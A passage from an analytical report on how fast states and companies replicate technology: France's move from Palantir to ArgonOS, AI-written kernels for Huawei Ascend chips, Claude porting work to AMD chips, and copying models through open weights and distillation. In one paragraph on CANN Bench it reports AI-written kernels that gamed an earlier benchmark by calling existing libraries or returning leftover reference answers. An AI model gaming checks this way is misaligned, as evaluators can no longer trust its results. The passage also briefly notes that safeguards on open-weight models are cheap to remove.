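The third renewal was explicitly temporary, "pending the deployment of a new sovereign tool". Six months later, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ChapsVision had been chosen, and presented the decision as part of a drive for French autonomy in digital technology and AI (Euronews, *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm*, 2026). *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the replacement as ChapsVision's ArgonOS.

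CNA's *France's DGSI intelligence agency plans multi-year transition from Palantir to French rival* reports that Palantir said its contract remained fully in force, and that Lecornu's office then clarified that the transition would probably take several years. Palantir was responding to some headlines that suggested it was already being replaced. If the contract runs its full three years, the DGSI will still have access to Palantir in late 2028, 12 years after that access began.

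France is replacing what Palantir's software does, but there is no sign that it has copied the code. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir renews DGSI contract* lists integration, support and assistance as part of Palantir's contract, so ChapsVision's staff will presumably have to learn how the DGSI organises its data and how its analysts work, which Palantir's staff have had ten years to do. Access to the data should be less of a problem, because Palantir says that all the French data is stored in France under the DGSI's control.

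### ARTEMIS and military AI

*Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022), published by the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, described the aim of ARTEMIS as a "sovereign and secure" system for processing large amounts of data. SDQuébec's summary of a Les Echos article described Athea as a future European champion able to compete with Palantir.

According to C4ISRNET's *France approves final phase of Artemis big-data processing platform*, delivery was expected in 2023, six years after the project began. Thales' *ATHEA selected by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces* reports that about 100 specialists had spent more than a year preparing the platform for wide use before the June 2022 order. It is unclear whether Athea delivered on time. Thales' *ARTEMIS.IA* now claims more than 50 applications and over 100,000 users at the defence ministry, including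 on a secret network. These figures come from the developer and do not measure how much people use the system or how it compares with Palantir's.

ARTEMIS's developers could start from open-source components, but the remaining work still took years. Athea had planned to serve intelligence and internal security organisations as well as the armed forces, according to DefenseMirror's *Thales, Atos Form JV for Big-data, AI in Defense* (2021). The DGSI nevertheless renewed its contract with Palantir and then chose a different French company. Perhaps the DGSI's needs differ too much from those of the armed forces, or that company's product, ArgonOS, was better.

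France has kept investing in its own military AI. In May 2024 it created a defence AI agency to avoid depending on other countries. The agency is working with Airbus on a contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to weapons and information systems.

The best-known American platform of this kind is Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. Google gave it up under pressure from its staff, and Palantir took it over in 2019, according to *Palantir wants to 'defend the West,' but the West is wary* (2026). American forces have since used it to help identify targets in the war with Iran. The handover shows that a government can keep a programme going after changing suppliers. But the Pentagon could give Palantir access to its data and users, which a foreign government would not get by stealing Maven's code. That government would have to connect the software to its own sensors and weapons,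 then train its officers to use it.

A government copying Palantir's platform would also have to catch up with a fast-growing company. Palantir's revenue from the US government reached $687 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

### How much these cases can say about speed

The CIA found that Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared three to seven years after the originals. It put Soviet minicomputers four to six years behind and mainframes seven to eight. These delays are not independent evidence, because all the products came from the same planned economy and many relied on the same weak suppliers. The figures also measure the delay until the first machines appeared, which matters less for a compute lead than the delay until a country has enough of them.

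It is even harder to calculate a rate from the French evidence. The DGSI depended on Palantir for ten years, but that isn't how long a replacement took to develop. ARTEMIS has a clearer starting date, but its planned six years included time to define what the armed forces wanted, and there was no single original platform to compare it with.

Selection bias affects these cases too. A government that replaced a foreign product without much trouble would attract little attention, so an average of these cases would probably overstate the usual delay.

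In the dated examples, a first working version took roughly three to eight years. Huawei's removal of Android's code from HarmonyOS also falls within that range. This evidence is enough to doubt a forecast that a state will reproduce a major platform in a few months, but not enough to predict whether a particular attempt will take four years or eight.

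## Moving AI software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's

Governments took years to reproduce a platform when people wrote all the code, but AI systems can now write much of the software that a new chip needs. In tests published in 2026, they produced mostly correct kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, often about as fast as Huawei's own, as long as experts had explained how the chips work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told investors that Claude had taken about three days to do a job on AMD chips that could have taken up to 12 months. That job covered one part of running one model. None of the Ascend tests involved training a large model across thousands of chips, which DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to do in 2025.

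### From a line of PyTorch to work on a chip

Researchers can write a model in PyTorch without specifying how a chip should do the arithmetic. The line `y = torch.relu(x @ w)`, for example, multiplies two matrices and replaces any negative results with zero. If the data is on an Nvidia chip, this happens in five steps:

1. Python passes each of the two operations to PyTorch's dispatcher, which works like a lookup table.
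2. The dispatcher checks which kind of chip holds the data and finds the code registered for that chip.
3. For the multiplication, this code calls cuBLAS, a CUDA library that picks a kernel to suit the size of the matrices. For the second operation, PyTorch has its own kernel, written in CUDA's version of C++.
4. CUDA puts both kernels in a queue, and Python moves on without waiting for the results.
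5. Nvidia's driver sends the work to the chip, where thousands of threads each calculate a small part of the answer.

CUDA comes in at the third step, and the earlier steps are the same for any make of chip, so Huawei doesn't need to replace PyTorch. Its plug-in, torch_npu, adds a new device type called "npu" (neural processing unit, a common name for an AI chip) and registers code to run each operation on it. When the data is on an Ascend chip, the dispatcher finds Huawei's code, which calls CANN instead of CUDA.

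Huawei introduced CANN in 2018, so it has already spent about as long on it as the slowest state projects took to reach a first working version. CANN now has a counterpart to most of what Nvidia supplies:

| Purpose | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Language for writing kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS and cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
| Templates for fast matrix kernels | CUTLASS | CATLASS |
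| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Measuring where the time goes | Nsight | msprof |

A CUDA programmer mainly divides the work among threads, and the chip switches to another group of threads when one has to wait for data. An Ascend C programmer has to plan the movement of data explicitly. One part of the program runs on the ordinary processor that controls the AI chip, and cuts the data into tiles small enough for the chip's internal memory. The other part runs on the AI chip and copies in a tile, does the calculation and copies out the result. The chip has separate units for matrix arithmetic, for simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers and for moving data, and a fast kernel keeps all of them busy at once.

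Good tiling matters because moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. In *CANN BENCH*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculated the shortest possible running time for each of 1,060 test cases on an Ascend chip. Data movement set the limit in 63% of them, and matrix arithmetic in 11%.

### What the plug-in leaves to developers

In the easiest cases, a developer changes "cuda" to "npu" in a few places, and Huawei supplies a tool that makes most of these changes automatically. The model definition, data-loading code and training procedure can stay the same. A company with a fairly standard model can switch to Ascend without its staff learning Ascend C.

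The plug-in, torch_npu, cannot redirect the custom CUDA kernels that many AI developers write to make their models faster. Somebody has to write an Ascend version of each kernel or rebuild the operation from standard pieces. Rebuilding is easier but can make the operation very slow, because the chip may write intermediate results to memory after every piece and then read them back. One operation from DeepSeek's research takes about 100 steps when built this way. In *CANNBOT-CAKE*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined those steps into one kernel that ran about 30 times as fast.

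New model designs keep adding to this work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026, mixes three types of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each part of a text to the others. It also connects its layers in an unusual way. When AMD's engineers adapted the model's training to their company's chips, they found that each of these choices broke an assumption in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training program. Ascend developers presumably face similar problems with each new design. Gao and colleagues, who work for Huawei, doubt that people writing kernels by hand can keep up with the growing number of operations and number formats.

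Faulty kernels are also hard to find because many run without crashing. For instance, if a list of numbers does not divide evenly into tiles, the kernel needs extra code for the leftover part. Without that code, the kernel still compiles but returns wrong answers only at the end of the list. Even a correct kernel rounds numbers slightly differently from its Nvidia equivalent, so a developer whose model behaves strangely on Ascend has to work out whether the cause is a mistake or harmless rounding.

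The plug-in does little to solve the problems of running thousands of chips together. It can pass PyTorch's communication commands to HCCL, but engineers still have to keep chips from waiting for one another and to recover when one fails.

Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, which should help with the missing kernels and the debugging. Outside developers can read the code to find out why an operation is slow and perhaps fix it themselves, instead of waiting for Huawei. Huawei now uses the Chinese hosting site GitCode to publish kernels, a benchmark and AI tools for writing more kernels. The benchmark carries Huawei's own licence rather than a standard one like PyTorch's, so a cautious company will want a lawyer to read the licence before building on the code.

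Alibaba released the software for its own AI chips in 2026. This gave Chinese developers more code but divided their attention, because a kernel tuned for Huawei's chips will not run well on Alibaba's, if it runs at all. China now has several small platforms that each need their own libraries and experienced programmers, while everyone who uses Nvidia's chips shares one.

### Tests of AI-written Ascend kernels

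Three research teams reported in 2026 on AI systems that write Ascend kernels. Their results are not directly comparable, because they used different tasks and chips:

| | AscendCraft | AgenticCANN | CANNBot-CAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Main test | 52 fairly simple kernels | 14 simple kernels | 53 operations, from simple to very complex |
| Correct | 90% | 86% | 100% of public test cases, 98% of hidden ones |
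| Speed | 46% at least matched PyTorch on the same chip | From slightly slower to 2.7 times as fast, in a separate test of six operations | 1.33 times as fast as the baseline on average |

In *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an AI model first wrote each kernel in a simplified language that hides the most awkward details, then translated it into Ascend C in stages. After each stage, the system compiled the code and returned any error messages to the model. The model also had sample programs that human experts had written for each type of operation. Of the 52 kernels, 47 gave correct results.

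All five of AscendCraft's kernels for training optimisers, which adjust a model's weights, matched or beat PyTorch's speed, but none of its 11 kernels for pooling or for adding up long lists reached 80% of it. Wen's team left out matrix multiplication and convolution because Ascend's tools for them work differently. This was a big omission because matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model.

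Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCANN*, concentrated on how much an AI model needs to be told about the chip. They used DeepSeek's V4 models and prepared short notes on how Ascend works, its strict rules, and how to divide up data, along with some working examples. Without any notes, the system never produced a valid kernel for anything harder than an operation that treats each number separately. The notes made a large difference for layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales numbers inside a model:

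| Information given to the AI model | Attempts that produced a correct kernel |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| How the chip is programmed | 40% |
| The above and the chip's strict rules | 60% |
| The above and worked examples | 80% |
| Full notes, selected for each stage of the work | 90% |

One of the strict rules is that data must line up with 32-byte blocks of memory, and breaking it caused about 40% of the initial failures. A programmer can learn the rule in a minute, but an AI model that has seen very little Ascend code will probably not guess it.

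The evidence for AgenticCANN's broader claims is weaker. Qiu's team report validating it on 54 operations, but the runs for about 40 of them ran out of budget, and the paper gives no results for those. On the 14 remaining operations, all simple, the notes raised the number of valid kernels from eight to 12. A repeat run without notes produced nine, so some of that gain could be luck. The system also failed completely on one operation that combines arrays of different shapes.

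### Huawei's own benchmark

Gao and colleagues' CANN Bench benchmark is much harder. Its 53 operations include matrix multiplication and the complicated attention kernels in recent models. Each has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, with awkward sizes and extreme values. The hidden cases make it harder to pass with a kernel that works only on examples the developer has seen.

A kernel can score up to 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct answers and 50 for speed. Matching the speed of the existing PyTorch implementation on Ascend earns half of the speed points, and reaching the chip's calculated limit earns all of them. A kernel that is always correct and exactly as fast as the PyTorch implementation therefore scores 75.

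CANN Bench also has to guard against cheating, so it gives no speed points unless it can trace the work to the submitted kernel. On an earlier benchmark for Nvidia chips, some AI-written programs called a library that already did the job, and others did nothing and returned the correct answer that the reference program had left in memory.

CAKE, the system built by Pan and colleagues, scored 78.6 out of 100. All its kernels compiled and passed every public test. Its public score of 79.3 implies an average speed mark of about 0.59, where 0.5 matches the existing code and 1 is the hardware limit. CAKE therefore did somewhat better than the existing code, but most of the possible improvement remained.

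The hidden tests revealed more problems. CAKE passed 98.3% of them, but 15 of the 53 operations failed at least one. On the eight hardest operations, the average score fell to 63. A kernel that fails on one unusual input in 80 could still cause trouble for a company that handles millions of customer requests.

A typical user might also get worse results. Pan's team took the best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark, separately for the public and hidden tests, so no single run achieved the published scores. Several Huawei engineers built both CAKE and CANN Bench, so an independent test would be more convincing, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

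### How the speed compares with hand-written code

The largest speed-ups in these papers mostly come from comparisons with a chain of standard PyTorch operations, which is easy to beat. The speed-ups are smaller when the comparison is with carefully written kernels. Gao and colleagues describe another system, AscendOptimizer, that made 127 operations from Huawei's own code library 1.19 times as fast on average. AgenticCANN's version of softmax, an operation that Huawei's software already handles well, was 2% slower than the existing one.

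A skilled developer can still improve on the code that AI systems write. Wen's team used AscendCraft to produce two kernels for a new DeepSeek design, and both worked the first time. An experienced Ascend developer, with help from an AI model, then made each about 2.4 times as fast in less than a day. Companies still need experts for this kind of improvement, but a company with a few of them benefits because they can start from working code.

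A much faster kernel can make a whole model only slightly faster. Qiu's team made one operation in Huawei's Pangu model up to 6.65 times as fast. That operation had taken only about 11% of the running time, so they estimated that the whole model would need 8–10% less time.

CAKE's longest published optimisation took 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to a language model. It worked on the DeepSeek operation that had needed 100 steps, and roughly halved the running time of CAKE's own first version. The final kernel still took an average of 12.6 times the theoretical minimum, although no real program could reach that minimum because it assumes perfect conditions. The first official submission failed 12 of its 20 tests because CAKE had developed the kernel on one Huawei Ascend chip and the benchmark ran it on another with fewer cores. An AI system that writes kernels therefore needs access to the exact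 hardware on which its code will run.

### A shortage of code to learn from

AI models are much worse at writing Ascend C than CUDA, and all three teams blame a lack of public examples. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which models got at most 2.1% of Ascend kernels right on the first attempt, compared with 44–53% of CUDA kernels. Wen's team cite a higher figure, 13%, for Claude Sonnet 4 on simpler tasks. The studies behind these figures tested models that are now old, so current models probably do better.

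Programmers have been publishing CUDA code since 2007, and AI models have learned from it. This adds to CUDA's network effect in a new way, because the more code people have written for Nvidia's chips, the better AI systems are at writing it now. AI-written code could therefore strengthen Nvidia's position even as it makes other chips easier to use.

But the shortage seems fairly easy to work around. Qiu's notes on layer normalisation fit on a single page. Another team, according to Gao and colleagues, trained a model on Ascend examples and raised the share of medium-difficulty kernels that compiled within ten attempts from zero to 95.5%. A third team gave its system a record of what had worked before, and the share of correct kernels rose from 11% to 83%. None of these methods requires millions of lines of public Ascend C code.

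Huawei can also spread some of its experts' tacit knowledge through CAKE, which records its failures and successful fixes in a shared wiki that any customer's AI model can read. People review important entries before other users' AI systems rely on them. Pan's team has not measured how much the wiki improves the results, though.

New hardware makes some of this knowledge outdated. The Ascend 950 introduced two new ways to program its vector units, and there was probably almost no public code for either when the chip appeared. One of the two organises up to 2,048 threads into groups of 32, much as Nvidia's chips do. This similarity should help people and AI models apply knowledge of CUDA, and Huawei may have chosen the design partly for that reason.

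### DeepSeek's experience

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, after Chinese officials encouraged it to use them. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for running the model. The report relied on unnamed sources, so some details may be wrong.

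If the report is accurate, it is stronger evidence about training than any of the kernel tests. Few Chinese companies would have had a better chance than DeepSeek, which is well known for its skill with low-level chip software and had help from the manufacturer's staff. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips and slow connections between them as well as poor software, so better kernels alone might not have been enough.

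Running a finished model is much easier than training one. Training needs a second set of kernels that work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. It also keeps thousands of chips working on a single job for weeks, and a small numerical error can build up until the model stops improving. If a chip fails while serving a model to users, some of their requests are interrupted, but the company can send those to another machine.

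DeepSeek returned to Huawei's hardware for its V4 models, but it is unclear how much of their training, if any, took place on Huawei's Ascend chips. Although Huawei's customers can also run other Chinese models on Ascend, such as GLM-5.2, this doesn't show that the training problems of 2025 have been solved. A leading model trained entirely on Ascend chips, with the number of chips and interruptions disclosed, would be much better evidence.

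### What Anthropic moved to AMD chips

Anthropic made its claim about AMD in a presentation to investors before its stock-market listing. According to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to adapt the prompt processing of one internal AI model to AMD's MI355X chip with usable performance. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, adds that such work could previously take up to 12 months and that Claude wrote almost all the kernels on its own.

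Prompt processing is the first stage of answering a request. The model reads the whole prompt at once, which mainly requires a lot of arithmetic. It then generates its answer piece by piece, which depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. Neither account of the investor presentation mentions generating answers or training a model. Performance could also be "usable" even if the AMD chip cost more than an Nvidia one for the same work.

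Anthropic had told a similar story in July 2026. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, described at an AMD event how one engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X machines and told it to get them running. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the engineer left Claude to work over a weekend and came back on Monday to a chart of steadily rising performance. This may well have been the same project. 李 calls it a complete adaptation, but the wording for investors is narrower and probably more careful.

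Twelve months is the upper end of Anthropic's own estimate of the time saved, and 快科技 put it at half a year in its headline. The saving also depends on what tools a company already has. The software firm Modular got its platform running on the same generation of AMD chip in 14 days in 2025, and claimed top performance. But Sharpe, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* that Modular had spent several years building a system that makes new chips easier to support. Claude probably saved Anthropic months of work, but a company with Modular's software would have saved much less.

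Anthropic also had commercial reasons to present the result favourably. It was trying to sell shares, and its July agreement with AMD included an equity investment of up to $5 billion. But it also plans to install up to two gigawatts of AMD's newer chips, which would be reckless if it didn't expect its models to run well on them. AMD says that Anthropic was already using the MI355X when they made the deal. According to AMD, the two companies have also started a multi-year project in which Claude will help improve AMD's software and tune programs for its chips, so they evidently think there is more to do after the one weekend of work.

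AMD's chips were a good place to try this because ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has a programming language that closely imitates Nvidia's, so much of what an AI model has learned about CUDA applies directly. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are also open source, which lets an AI system see how they work, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. NAND Research reports that AMD also writes instructions for coding agents on how to use ROCm. Huawei is taking similar steps with CANN and CAKE, but its programming language, Ascend C, has much less in common with CUDA.

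### Who gains from cheaper switching

The strongest reason to expect AI-written code to weaken CUDA for everyone is that kernels are reusable. Chinese companies don't each need the best AI model or their own Ascend experts, because Huawei could use AI to write most of the missing kernels, check them and include them in CANN for all its customers. AgenticCANN, which runs on DeepSeek's open-weight V4 models, also shows that useful systems don't depend on American models. It's less clear whether CAKE depends on one, because Pan and colleagues identify the model in their published examples only as "FrontierModel-A".

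The evidence so far suggests that companies with strong models, well-documented chips and experienced staff still have an advantage. Anthropic had all of these, and its engineers had already moved Claude between chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The Ascend systems achieved high success rates only after people had written notes, examples and tests for them. A small company with an unusual model and a poorly documented chip would have to do much of this preparation itself.

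Writing kernels is also only one part of CUDA's network effect. Customers choose Nvidia partly because thousands of others have already discovered what goes wrong in large training runs that last for weeks. An AI system can write a new communication library in a few days, but finding its rarest faults may take months on thousands of chips. Huawei needs large customers willing to put up with those faults, and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia for training suggests that customers are reluctant to do so when a better option is available.

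AI will probably make the lack of ordinary kernels a minor problem for Huawei within a few years, perhaps sooner. Progress was fast in 2026. AscendCraft left out matrix multiplication in January, and by October CAKE could handle it and far more complex operations. Reliable training on very large numbers of Ascend chips will probably take longer, because it depends on hardware and experience as much as on code.

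But easier switching between chips doesn't necessarily favour China. American companies can use the same methods to move between Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, which lets them buy whatever is available and bargain for lower prices. Chinese companies can do the same with chips from Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon, but they have far fewer chips to choose from.

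## Copying the models

Trained models are the cheapest layer of the AI stack to copy, because someone else has already paid for the compute that produced them. Copying them spreads capability but doesn't give the US or China more chips. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models they downloaded for free, and US officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of closed American models. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind the best American ones, and forecasters thought the gap might grow to nine months.

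### What a download includes

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips would take about six weeks to do that much work. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that size, anyone with a fast connection can download them in a few hours.

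The new owner can run the model on its own servers without the developer knowing. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on examples of a particular job) and sell the result under another name. Removing the safeguards is cheap. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee puts the price at a few thousand dollars of compute for a recent model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

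A fine-tuned model is the nearest thing to a fork at this layer, but it is harder to keep up to date. Someone who forks a program can import individual improvements from upstream, often within days. A new model's weights usually have nothing in common with the old one's, so the owner of a fine-tuned copy has to download the new model and repeat the fine-tuning and testing. If the developer stops publishing new models, the copy gets no more updates.

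The owner also lacks the training data and know-how behind the model, which Luong says developers have strong reasons to keep secret. Chinese developers often publish descriptions of their methods, but a company that wanted to turn Qwen into a much better general model would still need its own data, experienced staff and chips.

Developers can change the licence terms for later versions, as Redis and HashiCorp did. The House report says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

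Even a free model needs hardware to run. Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. Storing the weights alone, at one byte each, would take the memory of 13 H100s. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of them for each token it produces, which greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory it needs.

### How distillation works

A company that keeps its weights secret still has to show customers the model's answers, and a rival can train on those. Distillation of a closed model typically goes like this:

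1. The rival collects a large number of questions, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the teacher's answer. If the question is *x* and the answer consists of the words *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training minimises

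−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the next word. With an open-weight teacher, the rival can also see how likely the teacher considered every other word, which makes each answer more informative.

Distillation saves compute because the teacher's developer has already done the search for good solutions. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model tries each problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If a hard problem takes 1,000 attempts to solve well, the teacher's developer has to run all of them, and the student can then learn from the one that worked.

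Developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the American company Meta's Llama 3. (Luong's table describes R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, but only the smaller versions were.)

Suppose a leader has eight times as much compute as its rival, and distillation lets the rival match the leader's models after four months instead of twelve. The gap in capability has narrowed, but the leader still has eight times as much compute. The rival has also used a little of the leader's compute, since the leader's chips produced the answers it trained on. If the leader cuts off access to its models, the rival has to do more of the searching on its own chips.

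### The 2026 crackdown

According to the House report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The report concludes that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on this. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts see the companies' efficiency as another explanation for their progress.

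Both explanations are probably right, but it is unclear how much each contributes. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop.

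In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies began to restrict Chinese access more aggressively, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported. The House committees also want companies to share information about distillation attempts and the government to punish those responsible.

Stopping distillation completely would be difficult. A programming question from a distiller can look just like one from a paying customer, and a proxy network can spread millions of questions over thousands of accounts. Stricter checks would annoy honest customers. The House report also says American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which account checks would not prevent.

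If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the measure against distillation caused the slowdown, because the government also restricted access to chips in foreign data centres in November.

### How many months behind

The most direct way to measure the delay in capability is to take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. Published estimates use several methods, and some don't give months at all:

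| Source | Date | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh | November 2026 | 3 to 6 months | A commentator's overall judgement |
| House committees | September 2026 | 5 months | Matches one Chinese model to an earlier American one on hacking ability |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% | Compares performance, apparently using the LiveBench rankings |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | Compares the performance of top models |

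The first estimate, from the technology commentator Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), is not a precise measurement. The second relies on an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees use this example to argue that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, so the bigger change may be that anyone can now download a model with this ability.

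The percentages show a clearer trend. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a new low of around 3%, presumably from the same series. These figures can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the American scores were rising. A 6% gap is a six-month delay if the leader improves by 1% a month, but only a two-month delay if it improves by 3%. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink when the best models approach a test's maximum score.

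All of these estimates seem to cover only released models, and American companies have better unreleased ones. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model from September scored 181.8, while Fable 5.2, still the company's strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4. Anthropic's staff therefore had a better model than its customers did for at least two months. Adding those two months would turn a delay of three to six months into one of five to eight, although Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

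In late November, several writers predicted that the gap would widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months in its headline, and Parekh also used nine months. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the gap could grow through 2027. These articles appeared within four days of each other and may rely on the same forecast, so they shouldn't count as three independent predictions. Tao's article, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, also quoted a Chinese telecoms analyst who expected the gap to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive.

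Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A longer wait between releases lets a developer fall further behind the leader before it catches up. Suppose a new Chinese model is four months behind the best American model when it comes out. If American models improve steadily, the delay will grow to ten months by the next Chinese release if that takes six months, and to 16 months if it takes a year. China has several strong developers with different schedules, so the national delay should vary less than this, but an estimate made just after a major Chinese release will still understate China's usual delay.

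### American users of Chinese models

By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 100,000 models that developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Luong describes this as the largest such family on the site, and no American family had as many. Like GitHub's count of forks, the figure probably overstates adoption, since it presumably includes many models that hardly anybody uses.

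The House report names three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) gives figures from the investigation. An assistant based on Qwen helps Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each.

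Price is a large part of the attraction. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one widely used index, and cost $1.20 per million tokens (word fragments) compared with $4.81. Subsidies may explain some of that difference, because leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, according to the House report. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, since they downloaded the weights and run the models themselves.

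The House committees fear American companies will become dependent on these models. DoorDash estimated it could need six months to replace a model it had built into a larger system. That would be expensive but manageable, and DoorDash could keep using its existing copy in the meantime.

Free Chinese models might still erode the American compute lead indirectly, by reducing the income that American developers spend on chips. There is little sign of this so far. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, so it still uses American data centres.

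### Whether better methods can replace compute

Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December 2026, and parts of the essay suggest that a compute lead matters less than most people assume. Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心 also reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations to train any one model. About 30,000 H100s could perform that many in just over three months.

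Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Luong's figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶. McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions, and the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

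Methods also spread, sometimes from China to the United States. DeepSeek popularised large open models with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Kimi K2 also uses this design, which Luong says is now standard in leading models.

If every developer learned of each new method immediately, faster progress in methods would shorten the delay that a compute gap causes. Suppose each country's training runs stay the same size over time, the rival's runs are *R* times smaller, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *a* each year. The rival then trails by log *R* / log *a* years. If *R* is ten, the rival would be about two years behind if methods improved threefold a year, and about 15 months behind if they improved sixfold. The delays in the table are much shorter, so distillation may be shortening them, or the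 gap between the largest training runs may be smaller than tenfold.

A copied method may also help the rival less than it helps the leader. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods work better in larger training runs. In his invented example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The gap between leading American and Chinese runs is far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap in that example, so this effect probably puts Chinese developers at only a slight disadvantage.

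The more serious objection is that developers need compute to discover methods. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating synthetic training data and doing reinforcement learning all use so much of it. The limit of 10²⁶ operations applies to training a single model and excludes the experiments that showed how to train it.

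Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this research, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

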